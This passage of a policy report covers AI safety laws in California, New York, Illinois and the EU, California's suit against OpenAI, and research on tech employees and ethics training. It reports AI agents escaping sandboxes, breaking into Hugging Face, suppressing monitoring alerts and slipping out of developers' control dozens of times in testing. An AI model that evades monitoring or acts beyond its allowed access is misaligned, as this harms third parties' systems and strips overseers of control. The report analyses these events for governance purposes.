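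Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the company had to report the break-in.

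### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York first passed a stricter law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. A court could therefore have asked whether the model was safe enough, regardless of the company's own framework. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed changes she had negotiated with the legislature, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

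The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the ban on unreasonably risky models with rules copied largely from California. Unlike California's rules, New York's require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which could make it easier for the state to challenge a vague framework. The act also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, whose job will include reading what they publish.

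*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both the Illinois law and California's SB 53 require an anonymous channel for worried employees, with the same monthly updates, although the law firm presents Illinois's channel as an improvement.

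The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, would bar a developer from making the auditor's pay depend on the findings. The auditor would have to describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls, including how it empowers the senior staff responsible for them. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that senior staff had such authority at only two of the 16 companies they scored. The developer would have to publish the audit report within 30 days but could redact trade secrets and security details.

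The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is formally voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they comply with their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety and security chapter requires a safety framework, as the American laws do, but it also requires signatories to define what level of risk is acceptable and not to proceed with a model that exceeds it. They choose the level themselves, but they must send their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office.

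| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the code |
| Must it hold back a model that is too risky? | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so | Yes, by its own definition of acceptable risk |
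| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But the European penalty is for breaching the AI Act, and a company that departs from the code can still argue that it met the act's requirements another way.

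Private plaintiffs have a slightly better chance of suing under California's law than under New York's or Illinois's. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private suits over violations, while California's SB 53 does not. All three laws could also be short-lived. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

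### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over SB 53 began in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI hoped the coding model would help it regain the lead in AI programming. It was the first model that the company had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the rating required.

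The disputed safeguards are meant to control a model that pursues its own aims, for example by deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework as requiring these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said they were necessary only when this risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

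| | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | A High rating for cybersecurity | A High rating together with long-range autonomy |
| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the condition | Yes, by OpenAI's own rating | No, because tests did not show long-range autonomy |
| How clear the framework is | Clear, and OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the release | Ambiguous, so the safety report explained what it meant |

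Several outsiders agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the clause. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not seem ambiguous to him. Gallagher says that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. She writes for the Midas Project and presents its side as the accuser, but she also cites OpenAI's own safety report. It acknowledged that the company's measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, so someone at OpenAI had evidently noticed the problem before the release.

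OpenAI's own reading is also hard to apply because, as the company admitted, it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied instead on indirect tests and the judgment of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field at completing tasks autonomously. When a company can't reliably measure the condition that triggers a safeguard, it can apply the safeguard until it has a reliable measure, or leave it off until a test shows the danger. OpenAI left it off, which kept the release on schedule, although the company may sincerely have believed that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous.

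By this stage the public debate was largely about whether "High" in one sentence meant High alone. An engineer would want to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex could deceive its users or developers during a long task, and whether anyone would notice. If OpenAI read the clause correctly but its autonomy tests were poor, it could have complied fully and still released an unsafe model. It could also have broken the law, if the Midas Project was right, with a model that would never have harmed anyone.

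The episode fits poorly with the idea that legal caution governed the release. OpenAI could have added the wording about autonomy to its framework before the release, published its reasons and removed most of the legal risk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. A cautious lawyer with enough time would surely have asked for the amendment. Perhaps the lawyers weren't given that time, or thought the explanation in the safety report was enough.

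A court would have to decide how to read an unclear framework. When a contract is ambiguous, judges often prefer the reading less favourable to the party that drafted it. Doing the same here would give developers a reason to write clearly, while accepting any plausible reading the company offered would encourage them to be vague. The good-faith exception would help OpenAI defend its statement that it was "confident in our compliance", but as written it would not excuse missing safeguards.

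California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could settle the matter by bringing a case. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Bonta sued OpenAI nine months later, but over the testing of models, not the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because an unfair-competition claim can build on a breach of another law. But under the older laws, the state does not need to prove a risk to more than 50 people or decide what OpenAI's framework meant.

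California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which means something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to everyone who relies on the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

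The state uses OpenAI's safety assurances as evidence for its deception claim. According to the complaint, the company told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, isolated environments secure enough to stop them from causing damage outside. But the state says OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing experimental models, and in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face it "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

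OpenAI's managers may have ignored the signs and chosen speed over their own assurances, or they may have believed those assurances and missed the signs because their monitoring was bad. California can win on deception without proving which happened, because a statement can mislead the public under the Unfair Competition Law even if the company believed it. A win would therefore show that OpenAI's assurances were unreliable, but might reveal little about why.

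Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Even without a statute like SB 53, a voluntary internal policy can become legal evidence. It can show that the company knew what precautions were necessary and that its description of its controls was wrong, although a policy the public has never seen cannot by itself mislead the public. This gives lawyers at other developers a reason to prefer undemanding internal policies, much as GM's lawyers preferred reports without the word "defect".

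Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own recent disclosures. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as research it published a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise. OpenAI also told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure became a headline, though IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and a company that had looked less carefully for such incidents would have had fewer to report.

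Silence would not have protected OpenAI either, since the complaint also accuses it of stonewalling. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, it was much less open in answering the state's questions than in publishing findings of its own choosing. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for withholding some information, since detailed accounts of security failures could help attackers, and its lawyers have to protect privileged documents.

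OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also quotes him as saying the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour, and would keep working with Bonta's office. His point about other developers is fair, since Anthropic's models had breached three organisations by then. But if every laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on controlling its models.

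The state wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and to fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But in deception cases, courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties counted this way against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. An old law with a small penalty per violation can therefore expose a developer to larger penalties than SB 53, which has a $1 million maximum.

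Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI says it has already strengthened both, but an injunction could matter more than the company's own policies because OpenAI could not revise a court order.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission could do something similar nationally. An official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, separately from the inquiry it opened in 2025 into chatbots and children. The confirmation is not an accusation, and the agency might not challenge any particular safety promise.

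If it did, it would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affected their choices. A claim that a product is safe for teenagers easily fits that test. A stated threshold for biological-weapons capability fits less well, and a developer could argue that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of it. Business customers who give an agent access to their computer systems might care much more about a promise to keep the agent under control.

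The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order requiring the company to change its conduct, then seek penalties if the company disobeys. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. An AI developer that settled a deception case could likewise be bound by safety commitments that it could no longer rewrite when a competitor caught up.

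### Whether developers will keep their promises or weaken them

Legal penalties for breaking a safety framework could make developers more likely to follow it, but could also lead them to write frameworks that are easier to follow. SB 53 creates both incentives, but the second is stronger because the act penalises breaches and requires little more than a published explanation for amendments. In the earlier example, amending a promise cost the developer $1 million in bad publicity and breaching it cost $8 million. SB 53 adds up to $1 million to the cost of the breach but almost nothing to the cost of amending, unless the published reasons are embarrassing.

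xAI's conduct in 2025 shows what a developer could do before the law took effect. In August of that year it published a framework that, as Gallagher describes it, prohibited the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Under SB 53 a large developer that did this would at least need to find that exception in its framework. The law should therefore deter blatant breaches of clear limits, but a company could avoid the same trouble by never publishing a number.

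Google's framework uses softer wording, calling for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think reasoning mode, which scored 84.6% on a difficult test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro model. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, then added that it had done further tests before the launch. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was really running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google announced a week later, but her only evidence is the timing and the scores. Even if Google tested the model properly, outsiders could not tell from the framework what obligations Google had to them.

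Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the best evidence that legal duties lead companies to promise less. Calvin had criticised it as weaker than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and Gallagher adds that it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She concludes that Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, responded to the law by minimising its commitments.

Keeping the two documents separate may at least preserve a company's ambitious goals, which it might delete if every one could lead to a fine. The separation may also protect Anthropic less than it appears to. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages such risk, so Bonta could challenge Anthropic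 if it falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy.

Other changes since January 2026 are harder to attribute to the law. In February, OpenAI gave an explanation that narrowed the conditions for its safeguards, and it did so in a safety report that SB 53's ban on misleading statements already covered. The same month, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, but its stated reasons concerned competition and the policy's design. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began a revision that it described as a tightening of standards, which shows that developers can also respond to scrutiny by promising more.

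In this evidence, weakened promises are easier to find than better compliance. But there are few cases, and they come largely from a group that looks for violations. Nobody has counted how often developers kept to their frameworks before and after January 2026. Kept promises also attract less attention, because a watchdog has no violation to report when a company quietly adds a safeguard to avoid a fine.

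Illinois's audits should eventually supply better evidence about compliance, but they won't strengthen weak promises. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably pass Anthropic's compliance framework because the framework demands so little. She would prefer a system like the one for American company accounts, in which an independent body of experts writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to define good ones. An expert body could revise its standards faster than a legislature could, but many of its experts would have to come from the companies they were regulating.

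## What employees and managers say drives safety work

Employees who work on safety or ethics see which arguments persuade their managers to spend money or delay a launch. Researchers asked technology workers about this in four studies published between 2019 and 2023. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed people companies had put in charge of ethics. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, spoke to staff whose work involved responsible AI, including lawyers and salespeople. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, focused on employees trying to get ethics into AI products. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers about any ethical concerns they had at work.

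| Study | Who took part | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California | Interviews and fieldwork |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations, 21 of them in the United States | Interviews in late 2019, then a conference workshop |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics staff | Interviews, and about 40 hours observing talks and conferences |
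| Widder and colleagues | 115 people who work on software, on six continents | Survey from May to August 2022, and interviews with 21 of them |

Most of this evidence is from before ChatGPT, and much of it is about bias and privacy, not catastrophic risk. But the participants describe the same conflict that developers of the largest models face, between taking a precaution and meeting a launch date.

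### What persuades managers

Bad publicity seems to have prompted managers to act more often than the law did. Nearly all of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Most of the organisations in Rakova and colleagues' study acted only under external pressure, usually disastrous media coverage. Participants mentioned legal compliance as a further reason to act. Some had learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. This fits Meta's decision to delete its rules on romantic chats with children when Reuters asked about them.

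Lawyers become more important as a company grows. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said that data scientists and engineering managers take up ethics first, for ethical reasons, and that responsibility then passes to directors, senior executives and general counsel, whom some countries hold liable and who mainly want to protect the company. Another interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it. But some of the people Rakova and colleagues spoke to, at companies that checked for problems before anyone complained, described support and oversight from their legal teams.

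Employees who care about ethics adapt their arguments to these managers. A doctoral student who had worked at several companies told Ali and colleagues that she hardly ever said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. A researcher in the study by Widder and colleagues worried that a system for identifying faces would enable surveillance. He argued that the team was too small for that project and persuaded his managers to build a system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person.

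Anyone reading that project's records would find a staffing problem and no sign of an ethical objection. Internal documents may therefore understate how much conscience matters, because employees have good reason to present a moral concern as a legal or commercial one. This also makes it hard to tell whether the managers agreed with the employee's ethics or responded only to the business argument.

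### What employees expect from regulation

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that regulation would make company leaders take ethics seriously, especially if it carried financial penalties. They also wanted regulation to give them guidance. When one recommended software that compares how well a model works for different groups, engineers asked him whether they had to score 80% or 85%. He couldn't tell them, because neither the law nor the research supplied an answer. Some participants feared that rules would be too uniform, for instance by making every platform collect demographic information about its users.

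These predictions are about laws that mostly did not exist yet, and they come from people whose own position such laws would strengthen. Employees described the problem of competition more directly when they explained why voluntary measures fail. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company following rules that "kind of don't even exist" puts itself at a disadvantage. A research leader said that staff would ignore an ethics process that got in their way without adding value, because nothing obliged them to follow it. But people at industry events often presented ethics work as a way to avoid regulation, which would give a company a legal motive to do it voluntarily.

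In a larger survey, reported in *AI Ethics*, Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022) questioned 99 AI practitioners and legal professionals in 20 countries between September 2021 and April 2022. About 70% agreed that the lack of legal frameworks was an obstacle to ethical AI, and 69% said the same about the lack of monitoring bodies. Respondents were judging obstacles that the researchers had listed, and the largest group, 29%, practised law and may have been unusually alert to missing laws. The survey covered obstacles to ethical AI, not companies' reasons for paying for it.

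The most common answer in that survey, at 82%, was a lack of ethical knowledge. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, similarly reports that developers had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds but often did not notice how many ethical decisions they were making. Widder and colleagues argue instead that teaching engineers to spot ethical issues is not enough, because their participants had noticed the problem but lacked the power to fix it. The disagreement is partly a result of who took part. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had a concern, so they were unlikely to find that failing to notice ethical issues was the main problem.

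Research on privacy shows how engineers can respond once a law is in place. Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019), in *Engineering Privacy by Design*, interviewed six senior engineers about their readiness to protect personal data, which European law by then required. The engineers felt little responsibility for privacy and little control over it, and found dealing with the legal world frustrating. Six people are too few to represent a profession, and they may have felt little responsibility without thinking that privacy was the lawyers' job. But if engineers do leave a legal duty to the legal department, the law may produce more documents without changing the software much. *Inside the Organization* adds that engineers have to work around corporate deadlines and a market in which personal data is worth money.

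### Deadlines and revenue

Product teams were usually friendly to ethics staff until a recommendation threatened the schedule. A former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams would say they had no time because they had to launch. Leaders set launch dates partly to exceed investors' expectations. Another interviewee said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team in delaying a colleague's product, because senior managers gained nothing from it.

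Asking for a precaution late can also make it more disruptive and expensive. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any change meant a rush or a delay. Participants had better experiences when they joined at the design stage. In the opening example, the three-week safety review would cost the company $50 million because it comes just before a competitor's launch. If managers had scheduled it months earlier, it might have cost a small fraction of that. Managers can therefore make a safety measure look unaffordable by leaving it until the end, even if they don't mean to.

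Companies also asked for proof that ethics staff could rarely provide. One doctoral student had interned at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing its spread of harmful material. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship, and he had three bosses in three months. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed found it hard to show the effect of their work, because their employers mainly rewarded them for generating revenue. Eleven of the 26 interviewees did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed.

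Some companies had ethics teams that their managers did not know about. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their employer. A director told the researchers that he had never needed his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and such problems rarely arose. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. This resembles the symbolic compliance that Edelman found among employers, but it may be less calculated, since a company can hire an ethics team sincerely and then never give anyone a reason to consult it.

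A few participants described a stronger arrangement, in which every product needed an impact assessment at the start and a committee had to approve the sensitive ones. They generally liked this arrangement, which did not depend on having a sympathetic manager. Most of their peers elsewhere had to rely on persuasion and personal contacts.

The engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues got results most easily when the company already wanted the same thing. One found an error in safety simulations for construction cranes soon after several well-known crane accidents, and his employer investigated at once. He also worked on software that rounded a property's location in a way that could wrongly deny its owner insurance. He suggested flagging properties near a boundary for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

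### What objecting costs

An employee who asks for a delay takes a personal risk to protect people outside the company. One man who had started his previous employer's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected he would one day have to become a whistleblower, without protection. Ethics staff often had to tell a team to cancel a product although they were too junior to make that decision. Several participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines. Google said that she had resigned, while she said the company had fired her. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) gives her case and Microsoft's decision to lay off an AI ethics team as examples of the risk employees take.

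Money and immigration status affected how easily employees could object. Engineers told Widder and colleagues that having savings or no dependants had made it easier to refuse work, and that colleagues on American work visas might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. A director told one interviewee who objected to a project in the aid sector that his career in that sector was more or less over. Even if hundreds of employees think a release is wrong, their company may hear from very few of them. C in the inequality measures what managers care about, so it doesn't capture everything that employees believe.

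Refusing to do unsafe work sometimes changed management's plans. An engineer on hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk by rushing out an update. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Resigning had less predictable results. One client cancelled a project after a contractor left, but another hired someone else, and the engineer who had turned down that work wondered whether it would have been better to accept it and do it badly. At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted employees, oversight committees and outside directors to have a veto that no other consideration could override. OpenAI's directors had something close to that in 2023, but opposition from staff and Microsoft overrode it.

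Newer evidence suggests the problem has persisted. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) finds that raising ethical issues in software development still depends on individual initiative, with little institutional support. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 developers surveyed in 2024 had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. The research firm RIWI carried out the survey, and scholars in Oslo analysed it. The result shows how common unease is, but regret can follow from a small annoyance or a serious harm, and the respondents were software developers in general, not staff of the companies that build the largest models.

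### What staff at AI companies have said in public

Employees of the leading AI developers have given their views mostly through open letters and resignations. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that the companies' own governance structures were not enough to change this. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

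The signatories asked the companies for four promises: not to forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. They did not trust the companies to govern themselves, but in 2024 employees had few alternatives to asking for voluntary commitments. California's SB 53 now meets part of the request. It protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even when the company has broken no law. It covers reports to the authorities and inside the company, so an employee who goes to a newspaper gets less protection.

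Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name but said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. The letter is good evidence that some insiders feared retaliation and distrusted commercial incentives, but 13 people are too few to show how widely their colleagues agreed.

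When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's problem over four years. Jan Leike, who jointly led the team, resigned in May 2024, the same month OpenAI closed it. He wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power.

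No law required OpenAI to provide the computing power, and a promise spread over four years with no timetable would have been hard to sue over. The only reason to keep the promise was OpenAI's stated commitment to it, and products could have used the same processors. If Leike and Fortune's sources are right, the commitment did not outweigh the demand from products. OpenAI could say that most of the four years remained, and Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, but he had been in a position to know how much computing power his team received, so his account is stronger evidence than a general complaint about culture.

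Other departures are harder to use as evidence. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, left in October 2024 mainly because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, though he also wrote that no leading developer was ready for such AI. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for him and the organisation to let values govern actions. His letter suggests that Anthropic's staff feel the same pressures as OpenAI's, but he named no decision that outsiders could check.

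Staff have more influence when they act together. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 collective actions by technology workers and argues that such campaigns can counteract a company's drive for growth and profit. Google's 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance followed one such campaign. But employees do not always want what safety campaigners want. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff acted together to bring Altman back. Because AI researchers are scarce, their opinions affect D as well as C, and a company may keep a promise mainly to avoid losing researchers.

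### Who is missing from these accounts

People who talk to researchers tend to describe themselves as more principled than they were. Widder and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also that people remember a dispute differently once they know how it ended. Ethics staff also want more support for their work, which gives them a reason to say it lacks support. The managers who rejected their proposals rarely appear in these studies, and some may have been right that a proposed change would do little good. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies seldom talk about products they decided not to launch, so successful objections are probably under-reported.

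The researchers have interests too. Of the four who conducted Rakova and colleagues' study, two had ties to Accenture, a consulting firm that sells advice on responsible AI and benefits if companies think they need more of it, and another worked for Spotify. One of the researchers on Ali and colleagues' study worked at Google Research. These connections probably helped them find participants who trusted them, and their findings are unflattering to the industry.

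Large technology companies are also harder to study than small ones. Widder and colleagues interviewed 21 people, only one of whom worked for a large technology company at the time, and he did not talk about his concerns there. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Legal departments therefore affect what outsiders learn about their influence, and the most cautious companies may be the least represented in this research.

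OpenAI's exit agreements used to give departing employees a financial reason not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later disclosed the early tests of GPT-4 in India, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the restriction. Former employees' silence before then doesn't establish that they were satisfied with OpenAI's safety work, because they may have wanted to keep their shares.

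## Experiments on ethics training and codes of conduct

In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 82% of respondents believed that a lack of ethical knowledge holds developers back. If they are right, teaching developers ethics should change what they build. Experiments can test this by comparing people who received ethics training (teaching, codes or reminders with no penalty attached) with similar people who did not. Surveys can't settle the question, because people who have taken a course may overrate its effect on them.

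Training can affect knowledge, moral reasoning, stated intentions and conduct. Suppose the managers in the opening example take a course before deciding whether to skip the three-week safety review. They may learn what the company promised and which dangers the review is supposed to find. They may come to judge it wrong to skip the review and be able to explain why. They may say they intend to wait, and they may actually wait when the competitor is about to launch. Much of the research measures only the earlier outcomes, because researchers can test knowledge with a quiz on the last day of a course, while conduct may take years to observe.

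### A code of ethics for software developers

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes for people who work in computing. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. All imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, most adapted from posts on a website for programmers, and chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

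The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any dilemma, among students or professionals. The researchers also tracked whether the students had looked at the material, and the result did not change when they excluded two who had barely done so.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars polluted less when they detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 38% of those who had not. Each group had only about 50 people, so by a standard calculation the code could have changed that share by anything from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 24. The study could have detected a large effect but would probably have missed a modest one, and McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might have produced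 significant results.

The comparison was also narrow because the control group had just read that its employer cared about ethics. The experiment therefore tested what the text of the code adds to such a statement, not whether an ethical culture matters. Participants read the code once, for an imaginary job, and reported what they would do. A company that discussed the code every month and promoted people who followed it might get a different result.

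Other writers have drawn broader conclusions from the study. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, cites it as showing that ethical principles have no significant influence on technology developers' decisions. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, use it to argue for regulating developers and their industry. Their recommendation may be right, but a study in which participants briefly read one code is weak support for it. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect.

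An unplanned comparison in the experiment may be more useful. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The two groups were not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. The scandal also cost Volkswagen about $30 billion, so the students who remembered it may have been thinking of the penalty as much as the pollution. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, too few to repeat the comparison.

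### Reminders, guidance and better data

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined work that engineers handed in rather than their stated intentions. About 400 engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's maths test scores from the biographical details in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. Most were students in a university machine-learning course, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were more experienced freelancers.

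A randomly chosen group of engineers received data from a representative sample of people. The rest received data with a realistic flaw, which the trial's registration, *Biased Programmers?*, describes as a selection bias against women. Some of the engineers with flawed data also got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and others got the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the flaw. Within every group, the researchers varied how strongly they rewarded good performance.

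| What the engineers received | What happened |
|---|---|
| Representative data | Their predictions were less biased, and about a third of the benefit came from engineers putting in more effort |
| A reminder about bias | Their predictions became more accurate, but mainly because errors were less scattered |
| The reminder and a technical guide | Those who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it and did worse than engineers who got only the reminder |
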